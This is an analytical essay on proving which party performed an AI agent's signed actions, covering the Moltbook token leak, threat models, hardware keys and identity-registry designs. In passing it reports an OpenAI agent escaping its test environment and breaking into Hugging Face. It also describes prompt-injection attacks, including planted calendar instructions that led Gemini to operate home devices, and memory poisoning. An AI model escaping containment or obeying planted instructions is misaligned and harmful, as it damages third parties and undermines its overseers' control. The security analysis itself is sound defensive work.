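# Attributing AI agent actions when the hosting infrastructure can forge them

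## Why a valid signature does not show who acted

An AI agent is a language model together with the code, instructions, memory and tools through which it acts. Agents send messages, publish software and move money, and the services that accept these actions rely on credentials to tell whose they are. A credential is anything a service accepts as proof of identity, such as a password, an access token or a signing key. Checking a credential can establish that somebody used the right secret, but not who used it. Attribution, which means determining who acted, is harder for agents than for people because the company that wrote the agent, the organisation that runs it and the owner of the machines it runs on may each be able to use the agent's secret.

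### Moltbook

Moltbook, a Reddit-style discussion site launched in January 2026, reserves posting for AI agents but lets people read along. Each registered agent had a token, a secret string that its software attached to every request, and the site treated any request with that token as the agent's. At the end of January, security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly and the cloud security firm Wiz independently found that anyone on the internet could read those tokens in the site's database.

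The tokens were exposed because Moltbook had no working rules on which rows of its agent table a visitor could see. Moltbook kept its data with a hosted database service whose customers normally publish an access key in their web pages, which is harmless as long as they also set such rules. 404 Media's *Exposed Moltbook Database Let Anyone Take Control of Any AI Agent* gives O'Reilly's description of the flaw, including his view that two database commands would have protected the tokens. The outlet checked the flaw by using the exposed data to update O'Reilly's own Moltbook account, with his permission.

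Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports the exposure of about 1.5 million agent tokens, 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations between agents, some of which contained keys for other companies' services. Anyone with a token could take over the account it belonged to. Wiz's researchers also found that they could rewrite posts without a token, and confirmed this by editing a live post.

Separately from the leak, Wiz found that Moltbook could not tell whether an "agent" was an AI or a person running a script, because both posted through the same kind of web request. The 1.5 million agents belonged to about 17,000 human owners, an average of roughly 88 each. Gal Nagli of Wiz told Fortune (2026) that he could have registered a million more in minutes.

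Wiz contacted Moltbook's team about the leak at 21:48 UTC on 31 January, and the team closed the database in four rounds, the last at 01:00. After the first two rounds, strangers could no longer read the tokens but could still change what any agent had posted. Closing the database did not disable tokens that somebody had already copied, which stop working only when the site replaces them. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), a study of how much of the site's content people had prompted, describes a token reset after which operators had to log their agents in again.

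A separate problem, which patching the database could not fix, was the lack of any check on what was behind an account. *When Agents Talk* (2026), another study of the platform, found people bypassing its agent verification to run spam campaigns. Neither Wiz nor 404 Media describes a malicious takeover during the exposure, but nothing in a post from that period would reveal one. Tran (2026) concluded in *Lessons from Moltbook* that any given account could have been a genuine agent, a hijacked agent, a human's script or a human.

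### Signatures and tokens

A digital signature removes the weakness that made the Moltbook leak so complete, but it still does not show who acted. The signer has two matching numbers, a signing key (or private key) that stays secret and a public key that anyone can have. To sign a message, software condenses it into a short number of fixed length, called a hash, and combines the hash with the signing key. A verifier, meaning whoever checks the evidence, recomputes the hash from the message and tests it against the signature and the public key. The test fails if anyone has altered the message since it was signed.

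The current US government standard, NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), approves three families of signature algorithms. RSA is the easiest to follow, and small numbers are enough to show how it works. Suppose the public key is the pair 33 and 3, the signing key is the pair 33 and 7, and the hash of a message is 5. The signer raises 5 to the seventh power, which gives 78,125, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 14, as the signature. The verifier raises 14 to the third power, which gives 2,744, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 5, which matches the hash. Real keys are hundreds of digits long, and security depends on how hard it is to work out the signing key from the public one.

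Nothing in this arithmetic refers to a person, a program or a machine. Whoever has the 7 can produce the 14.

The standard defines the owner of a key pair as the entity *authorized* to use the private key, so ownership is a matter of permission, and the security of the whole system depends on keeping that key secret. To conclude that the owner signed, a verifier needs a mathematically valid signature but also needs, among other things, assurance that the public key belongs to the named owner. This usually comes from a certificate in which a trusted authority vouches for the link. Without that assurance, the standard notes, anyone could generate a key pair, sign a message and claim to be the President of the United States. It also warns that if another party generates the key pair for the owner, that party must be trusted not to masquerade as the owner. This matters more for an agent than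 for a human with a smart card, because an agent's credentials nearly always come from somebody else, typically the person who set the agent up.

An access token of the Moltbook kind involves no arithmetic. Jones and Hardt (2012), in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, define a bearer token as one that works equally well for every party that has it, with no need to prove possession of a key. The client sends the secret itself with each request, so the service sees it every time and may store it, and it can turn up in a log or a readable table. A signer sends only signatures. If Moltbook's table had held public keys, a thief who read it would have come away with nothing that could sign. (A thief who could also write to that table might have swapped in a public key of their own, which is a different attack, and signatures do not stop it.)

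Agents still authenticate mostly with simple secrets. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026), which proposes better credentials for agents, cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source programs that connect agents to tools. Of these, 88% required credentials and 53% relied on fixed keys or personal access tokens. Only 8.5% used OAuth, a protocol through which services issue tokens with a limited scope and lifetime.

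Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, distinguish two senses of non-repudiation, the property that a party cannot credibly deny an action recorded as its own. Key-holder non-repudiation is proof that a holder of the private key made the signature, and they consider it reliably achievable. Intent non-repudiation would add proof that a human understood and meant the specific effect. They call this an open problem and think more cryptography cannot solve it. If four parties can use a key, key-holder non-repudiation shows that one of them signed, but not which one.

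Some proposals overlook this problem. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), on a national identity scheme for agents in China, treats a signed record as non-repudiable evidence that a particular agent performed a particular action. That follows only if nobody else could have used the agent's key. The paper also makes the sounder claim that the scheme cannot attribute an action to a person whose agent's key never signed it.

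*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability, also relies on keys, but uses them to assign responsibility. Whoever possesses a key, or has delegated its use, is responsible for what it signs. A legislature could adopt that rule without knowing what happened in any given case, but the rule would not help an investigator find out. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) defines a more demanding standard, under which no party, including the agent and its operator, can later deny or alter which agent performed an action, its inputs and outputs, or its place in the sequence. This protects a record once it exists, but does not ensure that the record named the right agent in the first place.

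### What an agent consists of, and who controls it

When a person holds a key, there is an obvious candidate for who used it. An agent has several parts, and different people control them. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a framework for proving that an output came from a declared agent, models an agent as a core plus a set of tools. The core is the language model. It receives a transcript of everything so far and returns text, along with requests to use particular tools on particular inputs. Ordinary software, called the orchestration code, then carries out the requests, adds the results to the transcript and calls the model again. The orchestration code usually also attaches the token or obtains the signature, while the model only writes text requesting the action.

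| Part | What it does | Who can normally change it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Turns the transcript into text and tool requests | The vendor that serves it; the operator can also switch to another model |
| Orchestration code | Builds the model's input, carries out tool requests, handles credentials | The developer through updates; the operator; the host |
| Instructions | Set goals, manner and limits | The developer and the operator |
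| Memory | Carries notes from one session to the next | The agent, the operator, the host, and indirectly anyone whose text the agent stores |
| Tools | Reach outside services and bring back results | The operator chooses them; the outside service controls what comes back |

The developer is whoever writes and updates the agent's code, instructions or model. The operator deploys and runs the agent for some purpose, and the host, often a cloud provider, controls the machines it runs on. One company may be all three. On Moltbook, according to *When Agents Talk*, operators shaped their agents through a few text files that set out beliefs, personality, posting rules and what to remember between sessions. Some operators dictated their agents' behavior closely and others left much of it to the agent, but readers couldn't tell which from the posts.

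Most capable agents call a model over the internet from a vendor such as OpenAI or Anthropic rather than running their own, which makes the vendor the host of that part of the agent. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) points out that this splits the evidence. The vendor logs each model call against a customer account but does not see what the agent does in the world, while the service the agent acts on sees the actions but not the model calls behind them. When an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment in 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, Hugging Face had no standard way to identify OpenAI as the vendor from the attack traffic. The two companies made the connection only when their separate investigations met.

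### Ways to act in an agent's name

Ganesan, Grigor and colleagues, and Surapani and colleagues each give a threat model, a statement of who the attacker is and what that attacker can do. These models overlap a good deal, and together with Moltbook they cover six ways a party other than the agent can produce or shape an action that carries the agent's name.

1. Copying the key. A party reads the secret and uses it from a machine of its own. Ganesan's threat model includes malicious code that runs beside the agent with the same user rights, and the paper cites a 2025 attack in which tampered versions of a software package harvested 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines. Signing keys leak as easily as tokens if they sit in a file. Okta's *Agents run amok* recounts that O'Reilly found signing keys in the exposed control panels of OpenClaw, the software behind many Moltbook agents.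 Copying can give itself away if every signature carries a counter that must rise, because two users of one key will tend to collide.

2. Using the key in place. The secret stays where it is, and the intruder gets the software or chip that holds it to sign something. A hardware-bound key, which a chip will use on request but is built never to release, blocks copying and leaves this route open. Ganesan's design refuses requests from programs it did not launch itself. It sets aside the case of an attacker with administrator rights on a developer's machine, and on an ordinary laptop the operator has those rights.

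3. Steering the inputs. The agent acts, with its own key, on text that somebody planted. Outsiders do this through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in a web page, email or post that the agent will read. Tran cites an assessment that flagged 506 such attacks in Moltbook's first 72 hours. Surapani and colleagues describe a delayed form in which planted text enters the agent's memory and resurfaces in a later session as trusted background. A host can edit the inputs directly. So can an operator, and here the category gets blurry, since giving the agent instructions is the operator's job. Whether a given instruction counts as interference depends on how much say the operator was supposed to have.

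4. Running an altered or older copy. The host swaps in another model, as Grigor and colleagues assume it may, or the agent starts from a cloud image that someone has tampered with, which is one of Ganesan's cases. An older copy requires no tampering. Someone restores the agent from a saved state that predates a correction or a change of instructions, and the restored copy signs with the same key. Remote attestation, in which a chip signs a statement of what software it is running, is mainly an answer to altered copies.

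5. Resetting the credential. Whoever controls the recovery email, the service's administration panel or the company's central login system can obtain a fresh key or token and shut out the old one. Moltbook's exposed records included the codes for claiming ownership of an agent. Ganesan puts a compromised login system out of scope. A reset does tend to leave a trace at the service, because the new credential differs from the old, but everything signed afterwards verifies perfectly well.

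6. Releasing only chosen outputs. The host lets the agent run honestly and then decides what the world gets to see. Grigor and colleagues call this cherry-picking, and their own guarantee does not extend to it. They authenticate the outputs that a host delivers and leave the host's covert influence over the agent as an unsolved problem. The effect can be large. If an agent would approve some payment in one run out of twenty, a host that runs it fifty times independently has about a 92% chance of at least one approval, and that approval is entirely genuine.

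A party's access determines which of these it can do. An outsider who can only write things the agent will read can at first only steer it, though a steered agent may then reveal its keys. A model vendor can change the model or its answers without obtaining a credential. An operator that runs the agent in the usual way, on its own machine with the key in a file, can do all six, and a verifier who checks only the signature will not detect any of them. Grigor and colleagues cite cases in which developers posed as their own agents for financial gain.

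## What it means for an agent to control its credentials

An operator that keeps its agent's key in a file can use the key whenever it likes, so the agent does not control the key in any ordinary sense. It is less obvious what would have to change for the agent to control it. Lawyers and cryptographers have had to work out what controlling a key means, mostly because of cryptocurrency, where whoever can sign can spend. The early answer was that whoever knows the key controls it. Eggen, Jeng and Omlor (2026) compare the law in eleven jurisdictions in *Control and Ownership of Digital Assets*, and consider that answer out of date because newer wallets split control among several parties or leave part of it to software.

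### Five senses of control

"Control" can mean at least five things. Suppose an agent pays a small company's invoices. It can have each of them without the next.

- Knowing the key. The agent can read its signing key in a configuration file. The finance manager who set it up kept a copy, so the agent is not the only one to know it.
- Being the only one to know the key. This time the agent's software generates the key, and nobody else ever sees it. But any other program on the machine can ask the signing software for a signature and get one.
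- Being the only one able to use the key. The signing software now takes requests from the agent alone, but it refuses any payment that the manager has not approved. Nobody else can sign, and yet the agent doesn't decide by itself what to sign.
- Deciding what the key signs. The manager drops the approval rule. The bank can still cancel the agent's key tomorrow, or register a different one at the manager's request.
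- Being safe from reset and revocation. For this the agent would need an account that nobody administers, such as a blockchain account that answers to one key and has no recovery procedure.

An agent can have a later item on the list without an earlier one. In particular, it can use a key that it does not know, and security designers recommend this. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026), a survey of how agents connect to blockchains, advises that an agent should never hold a long-lived private key in its memory or files. In *AI Identity*, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) describe "token vaults", which keep the credentials and give the agent only a reference to them. The vault either makes the outside call itself or hands over a short-lived token for that one call, so an intruder who copies the agent's memory gets little of value.

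A proof of knowledge is a standard protocol in which one party convinces another that it knows a secret, usually without revealing it. *Complete Knowledge*, by Kelkar, Babel and colleagues, points out that a party can pass this test with a key that it is not free to use. In one example, Alice's key sits in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a processor whose work and memory the machine's own administrator is not supposed to be able to reach. The TEE signs any ballot for Bob and refuses all others. Alice and the TEE together can prove knowledge of the key, but neither Alice nor anyone else can use it freely. The paper calls such a key encumbered. Alice might well choose this arrangement, since it lets her sell her vote with a guarantee. *Liquefaction*, by Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues (2024), presents a wallet platform built to show how fragile the assumption that each key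 has a single owner has become.

As a remedy, Kelkar and colleagues propose a proof of *complete* knowledge, which a party can pass only if it could have recovered the key in readable form while producing the proof. One version uses a TEE program that reveals the key to its user on demand. Another uses Bitcoin-mining chips, which accept only unencrypted inputs, so solving the required puzzle is very likely to expose the key to whoever runs them. *SPoCK* (D'Antona, Hoffmann and Pietrzak, 2026) makes the prover compute its hashes one after another, which requires far fewer hashes and may work on ordinary hardware.

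This remedy provides the wrong guarantee for attributing an agent's actions. It shows that somebody on the prover's side can read the key outright, and for a hosted agent that side normally includes the operator. It also doesn't show that nobody else has a copy. A verifier who wants to know that only the agent signs would prefer a key that nobody can read, encumbered so that only the agent can sign with it.

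Revoking a key, unlike resetting it, does not let anyone sign in the agent's name. Revocation is therefore compatible with exclusive control, meaning that no party other than the agent can use, reset or replace a credential. (European signature law has a similar requirement, "sole control", for people who sign electronically.) Many designers want the power to revoke. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) calls the model in which possession of a key means unilateral control a poor fit for agents, and recommends spending caps, time limits, human approval above a threshold and emergency revocation. None of these measures has to let anyone else sign for the agent. Larsen and Moghaddam (2026), in *NostrAgent*, instead leave the agent's identity under its human operator's control. A signature under their design can be good evidence of what the operator authorized, but it is not meant to show that the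 agent signed rather than the operator.

### The sceptical argument

A sceptic can argue that exclusive control is out of reach for any agent that runs on somebody else's machine:

1. Whoever runs a machine can use any key on it.
2. Whoever can use an agent's key can do in the agent's name whatever the agent can.
3. Controlling a credential requires that nobody else can do the same things with it.
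4. So a hosted agent controls none of its credentials.

For an agent with a token in a configuration file, this seems right. The argument is weaker as a claim about all hosted agents.

On an ordinary server, the administrator can read a program's memory or call its signing routine, and checks made in software do not prevent this. The program SPIRE, for example, issues short-lived credentials to other software. As Otsuka and colleagues explain, it first checks properties of the requesting process, such as its user ID and a fingerprint of its software image, so another program on the same machine cannot simply ask for the agent's credential. But the operating system reports those properties, and the administrator controls the operating system.

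Isolated hardware is meant to make the first premise false. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* describes two common ways to protect an agent's key. One is to keep it in a TEE, which is meant to prevent extraction even if an attacker controls the operating system. The other is to divide it into shares on several machines, which sign jointly without ever assembling the key. Both make the key hard to copy, but a host can still request signatures unless the system guarding the key can tell which requests come from the agent. Splitting a key among five machines also doesn't protect it from a host that runs all five. The survey rates this kind of correlated failure, in which the agent, the rule-checking software and the signer are compromised together, as the most dangerous. So the premise isn't true of every machine, but rejecting it in a given case requires trust in a particular chip and the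 software on it, as in the tee_hee_he experiment, which gave an agent its own accounts.

A host that obtains an agent's signing key can act in the agent's name with any service that checks only a signature, as nearly all do, but a verifier could ask for more. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes certificates which show that a stated program produced a stated output from a stated input. A host with the key could still sign a payment, but it could not produce a valid certificate for a decision that the program never made. Grigor and colleagues aim for this under the name "host-independent autonomy". A blockchain entry stating that a model received a certain question and gave a certain answer is not enough because, as Allen and colleagues note, it does not prove that the model ran at all. An agent could therefore have exclusive control of its name with services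 that demand such certificates and no control of it elsewhere, even with the same key on the same machine.

The remaining question is whether control must be exclusive. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a legal panel that wrote guidance on control for English judges, distinguishes bank passwords from blockchain keys. According to DLA Piper's *The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT) Report on Control of Digital Assets* (2026), knowing the password to a bank account is not genuine control, because deleting an entry in the bank's ledger leaves the bank's debt to the customer standing. The holder of a blockchain key does have control, because they can use it to move the asset whatever a court decides. Most people use the word more loosely and would say that a customer controls a bank account, even though the bank can write whatever it likes in the account record. An employer can usually send email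 from an employee's address in the same way.

The bank customer does well without exclusive control because the debt exists outside the bank's records, and the customer can keep statements, complain to a regulator and sue. The sceptic's third premise is therefore too strict as a definition of control. But a hosted agent has almost none of these protections. Its operator can edit its memory, so the agent's account of events carries little weight against the operator's. It also lacks legal personhood, as Otsuka and colleagues observe, so it cannot bring a claim of its own.

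"Exclusive" also has a loose meaning in property law. *Control of Controllable Electronic Record* (New York State Senate, 2026), a section of New York's commercial code, allows a person's power over a digital asset to count as exclusive even if they share it with someone else. The exception is when the person can act only together with the other, while the other can act alone. An agent that needed its operator's approval for every payment, while the operator could pay without it, would therefore fail the test even if it could be a person in law. But the rule exists to settle who holds an asset, and two people can hold one together. It doesn't help an investigator who needs to know which of the two signed. Attribution requires strict exclusivity, because any second party who could have signed is another suspect.

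Control may be a matter of degree. In 2024 the Supreme Court of Victoria treated bitcoin as property because a key holder can deal with it and exclude others. The court left room for degrees of control because, as the Australian chapter in the volume by Eggen and colleagues notes, it did not say how much control ownership requires. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), a survey of agents on blockchains, likewise classifies agents by how much they do without people and, separately, by what assures others that they behave correctly, which might be a trusted operator, a TEE, a cryptographic proof or a financial penalty.

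These degrees of control don't fall on a single scale. An agent whose key sits in a chip may be safe from a thief who copies the disk but exposed to every program its operator runs. Another agent may be safe from its host but exposed to the staff of the social network where it has an account. It is more informative to name each party and what it can do, for example that the host cannot use the key if the chip works as designed, but the social network can reset the account. Stated this way, the reply refutes the claim that hosted agents control *nothing*. It doesn't help much when the agent is protected only against strangers, because in a dispute over who acted, the other candidates are usually the operator and the host.

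### Shaping the agent without touching its key

Even if the hardware works perfectly and only the agent can use its key, the developer still chose or trained the model, the operator wrote the instructions, and one of them can probably edit the agent's memory. If the operator adds an instruction to approve every invoice from a certain supplier, the agent will tend to approve them, and every signature will be genuine. The operator might even tell the agent to sign a particular message word for word. Exclusive use of the key then matters very little. This objection is harder to answer than the sceptic's, because better protection for the key does not address it.

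People are also shaped by their upbringing and employers, yet their signatures still count as their own, so some outside influence is compatible with acting for oneself. But an operator has powers over an agent that no employer has over a person. It can try different instructions on private copies of the agent, keep whichever instructions produce the answer it wants, and leave the live agent with no trace of the attempts. The comparison with people doesn't show that an agent can be under this much influence and still act for itself.

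A more practical approach is to distinguish influence the verifier knows about from influence it doesn't. Otsuka and colleagues define an agent's identity as the relationship between what someone declares the agent to be and what others observe it doing. Under this approach, an action belongs to the agent if the declared model, code and instructions produced it from inputs that arrived through the declared channels. If the operator publishes the rule about the favored supplier, the agent is biased but the approvals are its own, whereas secretly adding the rule to the agent's memory a month later is interference.

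This line is clearer for instructions than for memory or model weights. Memory is supposed to change as the agent works, so nobody can declare its contents in advance. Model weights can be declared, but Allen and colleagues report that even full access to them gives no generally effective way to detect a backdoor, a behavior that someone planted during training. A verifier could therefore correctly conclude that the declared agent acted and still not know whose purpose the action served.

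### Copies, backups and deceived agents

An operator starts a second copy of an agent, with the same weights, instructions, memory and key. One copy accepts an offer. Five minutes later the other copy, which has read a different email, turns it down. Both signatures verify. If the copies are separate agents, neither has exclusive control of the key, because each can sign in the other's name. If they are one agent, that agent still has exclusive control, but it has contradicted itself.

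The definitions of control do not determine which description is right. *How to Count AIs* describes an agent that starts seventeen instances of itself for one job, which could count as one agent or seventeen. A copy may also be more or less complete, since someone can duplicate the weights alone, the weights and the instructions, or the entire conversation so far. Otsuka and colleagues note that copies of a model file, a software image or an access key are cryptographically indistinguishable, and that only tying an instance to particular hardware can enforce a limit of one running instance.

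The same question arises over time when an operator restores a backup. For example, an agent signs a contract on Monday, and on Tuesday its operator restores Sunday's backup, which has the key but no record of the contract. If the other side asks the restored agent whether it signed, it may well say no, and that answer doesn't show whether it did. Only the agent has used the key, but the operator decided which version of the agent would keep using it. None of the five senses of control covers this power. *How to Count AIs* describes a different case, in which an agent receives new weights, then new instructions, then new context, until nothing of the original is left. If the agent keeps its key throughout, its signatures from before and after the changes all verify against the same public key.

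The deceived agent is an easier case. Unmitigated Risk's *From Persistent to Ephemeral* describes how researchers at Tel Aviv University deceived Google's Gemini assistant. They planted instructions in a calendar event, which the assistant read while summarizing its user's schedule. A later "thanks" from the user led it to operate devices in the user's home.

An agent that signs a payment after a trick like this still controls its key in all five senses, except perhaps that of deciding what to sign. A person whom a swindler talks into signing a contract has still signed it, even if a court later sets the contract aside. It makes sense to treat agents the same way. Investigators would record that the agent signed and, so that they don't miss the deception, make a separate finding about who supplied the text that led it to sign, whether an outsider or the host.

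### What a key names

Whether two copies are one signer depends on what the key is supposed to identify. Otsuka and colleagues distinguish four possibilities and warn that confusing them leads people to solve the wrong problem. The first two columns below follow their classification, and the other two apply it to copies and backups.

| What the key names | Typical evidence of it | Two copies sharing the key | An agent restored from a backup |
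|---|---|---|---|
| A model | A hash of the weights | One signer | The same signer, if the weights match |
| A configuration: instructions, persona, tools | A published description of the agent, a hash of its instructions | One signer, which may contradict itself | The same signer, if the configuration matches |
| A running instance | A short-lived certificate | Two signers, one using the other's name | A new signer, which needs a new key |
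| Delegated authority | An access token that names a person or company | Two representatives of the same principal | Still a representative, while the grant lasts |

In practice, many keys don't identify any of these precisely. According to figures cited by Otsuka and colleagues, 21.9% of organisations treat agents as having their own identities, while 45.6% run them on shared access keys. A signature or token from a shared key identifies, at best, a group of programs.

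People who talk about "the agent" usually mean something close to the configuration, since that gives it a role and a manner. A key for a running instance is more precise and handles copies properly, but in Otsuka and colleagues' terms, it authenticates the container and not the content. It shows which process is connected, but not which model or instructions are producing the words. One proposal they describe writes a hash of the model and software version into the agent's identity document, so that any change to the model invalidates the identity. The drawback is that a routine update then produces a new agent with no history.

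Unmitigated Risk, a security blog, argues for going further and issuing a fresh credential for every task, tied to a hardware-signed statement of which model is running, for whom and until when. An investigator could learn a lot about a single action from that credential. But a service would have to certify a very large number of keys, and Mark Novak, a reader of the post, objected that this service would need to be almost perfectly reliable. An agent with a reputation or a long-running account would also need something to connect one task's key to the next. Whoever makes that connection could certify a key of their own, so the power to act in the agent's name would move from the key holder to the issuer.

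Asking an agent what it is does not help a verifier decide what its key refers to. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) compares versions of models that identify as a set of weights, a single running instance or an agent. In four of the five models, the version that identified as an agent rejected deletion of its parameters less often than the version that identified as its weights. The answer depends on the self-conception the model was given, so the verifier has to use a rule set in advance to define what the key refers to.

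### Wallets, automation and autonomy

Companies that sell cryptocurrency wallets for agents often claim that a wallet makes an agent autonomous, because the agent can then earn and spend on its own. Allen and colleagues call this a misconception and trace it to two meanings of "autonomous". AI researchers call a system autonomous if it acts on what it perceives and learns instead of just following fixed rules. Allen and colleagues call this intelligence autonomy and think modern agents have a good deal of it. Blockchain developers call a program autonomous if others cannot easily tamper with it, censor it or shut it down, which is execution autonomy. Agents do not necessarily have execution autonomy, since an administrator can turn off the servers they run on.

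A wallet adds automation, but neither kind of control. It lets the agent make payments without a person approving each one, which conventional payment systems can also do. Other definitions don't separate automation from control. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in commerce between agents, counts a financial agent as autonomous if, among other things, it plans and carries out transactions independently and needs no human approval for each. An agent could meet that definition even if its operator holds a copy of the key.

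Attribution does not require execution autonomy, however. Allen and colleagues name unstoppable agents as one of the dangers of combining AI with cryptocurrency. An operator has good reasons to keep an off switch, and doing so need not weaken the evidence. Kelkar and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a voter sells her vote but can always take her TEE offline. The buyer can be sure that nobody else will cast the vote, but not that it will be cast. Someone verifying an agent's signature needs only the same guarantee, that either the agent signed or nobody did.

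## Keys locked in hardware and who can make them sign

Keys locked in hardware are the standard defense against key theft, and several designs for agent identity depend on them. Three kinds of device hold such keys. A hardware security module (HSM) is a hardened appliance or plug-in card that companies keep in data centers, where one module may serve thousands of customers. A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a small security chip, or a protected function of the main processor, found in most recent PCs and servers. A security token is a portable device, such as a smart card or a YubiKey, that its owner connects to whichever computer they are using.

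### Copying a key and using it

All three devices work in much the same way. On command, the device generates random numbers with its own circuits, computes a key pair from them and outputs only the public key. When software on the machine needs a signature, it sends the device a hash and gets a signature back. In the earlier RSA example, the machine would send the hash, 5, and receive the signature, 14, while the private exponent, 7, would never leave the chip.

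This blocks ordinary copying. Physical attacks can sometimes extract a key, but they generally require access to the device itself.

The operator or an intruder can still use the key without extracting it from the device, because a signing request contains only a hash and a reference to the key, neither of which shows who sent it. The device can require a PIN, but an unattended agent has to supply it, so the PIN has to be on the same machine, where the administrator can read it. Some tokens sign only after someone touches them, but a software agent can't do that, so the touch is evidence about a person who was present rather than about the agent.

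Keeping the key in a chip rather than a file helps an investigator mainly by narrowing the suspects from anyone who ever obtained a copy of the key to anyone who could send commands to that particular chip. An intruder loses this ability once the operator has cleaned the machine, but may already have had the chip sign messages for later use. Services can reject such messages by requiring each signature to include a fresh random number that the service chooses. On a hosted machine, the suspects still include the host and usually the operator.

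### A registry of agents and their chips

*Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026) proposes a worldwide scheme for agent identity based on such chips. Drake posted it as an individual proposal with the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards, but it has no official standing there. Each agent gets a permanent identifier in a single global registry, and companies called registrars check the evidence about the agent's chip and issue the agent's credentials.

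The registrar first has to establish that the key really is in a chip, since a signature looks the same either way. TPM manufacturers give every chip a unique "endorsement key" and certify it. In the proposal's May 2026 revision, Drake has the registrar encrypt a random secret in such a way that a TPM can recover it only if the certified endorsement key and the agent's new key are both inside that TPM. If the agent's machine returns the right secret, the new key must be in a genuine chip. (The October revision replaces this exchange with another one that serves the same purpose.)

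To use a service, the agent's machine uses the key in its chip to sign a fresh challenge from the registrar. It then receives an access token with a suggested lifetime of five minutes. Every request that carries the token also needs a signature from the same key over the request's address and content, so a copied token is useless on its own.

The scheme also limits resets. Adding or removing a device requires a signature from a key that already belongs to the agent, and registrars and registry administrators have no command for reassigning an identity. Each physical chip can only ever back one identity, so creating a thousand hardware-backed agents means paying for about a thousand chips.

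Some agents lack access to a physical chip, so Drake defines five tiers. The first three columns below follow the October revision, and the last lists who remains a suspect.

| Tier | Where the key is | Protection against copying | Who could still obtain a signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereign | A physical TPM | Strong | Whoever controls the machine |
| Portable | A smart card or security token | Strong | Whoever holds the token or controls the machine it is plugged into |
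| Enclave | A secure enclave in the processor | Strong if the vendor attests to it; otherwise the applicant's word | Any software whose requests the enclave accepts |
| Virtual | A virtual TPM or similar cloud service | Depends on the cloud provider | The cloud provider, and whoever controls the virtual machine |
| Declared | Ordinary software storage | None from hardware | Anyone with a copy of the key |

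An agent on a rented virtual machine will typically be in the virtual tier. Its "chip" is a service that the cloud provider runs, which may protect well against outsiders but is weak evidence in a dispute with the provider. Moving the agent to a server with a physical TPM would put it in the highest tier, but the host would still control the server.

Drake's October revision warns that a compromised host can use the protected key to act as the agent. The May revision puts malware on the agent's own machine out of scope because the scheme offers "identity, not host integrity". The October revision also states that the system "preserves attribution" when malware uses the signing interface. That is true only if attribution means tracing an action to a registered identity, because the signature doesn't show whether the agent or the malware acted.

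Two other features slightly increase the number of parties who could have signed as the agent. First, a party that can make the chip sign can also authorize a new device for the same identity, which turns temporary access into permanent access. The registry records the time of such changes, and an agent can choose a lock that prevents any further devices from being added, or a hold that requires the registrar to release each change. Second, the system relies on registrars. According to the proposal, a dishonest registrar could label a software key as hardware, and a thief with a registrar's own signing key could forge credentials for the agents that registrar serves.

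It is also unclear how closely the identity tracks any particular agent. The May revision "deliberately identifies the hardware platform, not the software running on it". The October revision describes the subject as an autonomous actor that can outlive its hardware, but the registry's evidence is still about keys in devices. An operator could swap the model and rewrite the instructions but still keep the identifier. The scheme is in beta, and Drake runs the registrar and both services that the proposal lists as accepting its credentials.

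### InterSAGE and the trusted kernel

*InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a set of security protocols for agents from different organisations, and draws a much stronger conclusion from a protected key. A central registry signs each agent's identity card, which links the agent's public key to a developer, a code package, an operator and a deployment setting. Someone who steals the operator's login can't use it to claim a different developer or different code.

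The agent does not hold its own signing key. A separate component called the kernel generates the key, keeps it, and signs a record of every action the agent takes. The agent's software can ask for signatures but never reads the key. From this design the paper concludes that if a record has a valid signature and the identity card checks out, "then the named agent did perform the recorded action". Spelled out, the argument is roughly this:

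1. The signature matches the public key on the agent's card.
2. Only the kernel has the matching signing key, so the kernel made the signature.
3. The kernel signs a record only when the agent has performed the action in it.
4. So the agent performed the action.

Cryptography supports the first step, and the second holds if nobody has copied the key. The third is an assumption about software. Zou and colleagues' security analysis explicitly assumes that the kernel "never signs payloads without authorization" and that no attacker can compromise its signing interface. If the host runs the kernel, this means assuming the host is honest. A host that can alter the kernel can make it sign a record of something the agent never did, and the signature will verify.

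The third step has a weakness even when the kernel is honest. In the paper's threat model, the attacker can take over the agent's application logic and make arbitrary calls. The attacker doesn't need the key, because the application is allowed to request signatures. The paper treats prompt injection that misuses an agent's legitimate permissions as out of scope, which is reasonable if a deceived agent still counts as acting. But an intruder may instead have replaced the agent's code, and the kernel would have to distinguish that case from deception. The registry checks the code's hash when it issues the identity card, but this doesn't establish what code is running when the kernel signs months later.

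The paper also makes a narrower claim that is easier to accept. An attacker who takes over the model or its memory cannot forge records from before the break-in, because the agent's software can't read the key or rewrite old records. This helps against outsiders but offers little protection if the suspect is a host that controlled the kernel from the first day.

Zou and colleagues do qualify their conclusion. An agent can deny a signed action by claiming that somebody compromised the kernel, and a verifier can then weigh that claim against records of how the agent was deployed and how well its key was protected. They define three levels of protection:

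- A file that only one user account may read, for development and testing. The machine's administrator can read it anyway.
- The operating system's keychain, for production use. It may have hardware behind it, but the operating system decides which programs can use the key, and the host controls the operating system.
- A trusted execution environment, for high-assurance use. Only here does the design try to keep the host out, and whether it succeeds depends on what the TEE accepts requests from.

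InterSAGE says that the key never leaves its "trust boundary" at any level, but at the lowest level that boundary is a file permission. Even at the level meant for production, the host can obtain signatures. So for a hosted agent at either of the first two levels, a valid record shows that either the agent or someone with administrative access produced it. The qualification about the kernel changes the conclusion for most ordinary deployments, and it should have been more prominent than a sentence after the claim. InterSAGE is a design paper, and its formal verification and adversarial testing are still to come.

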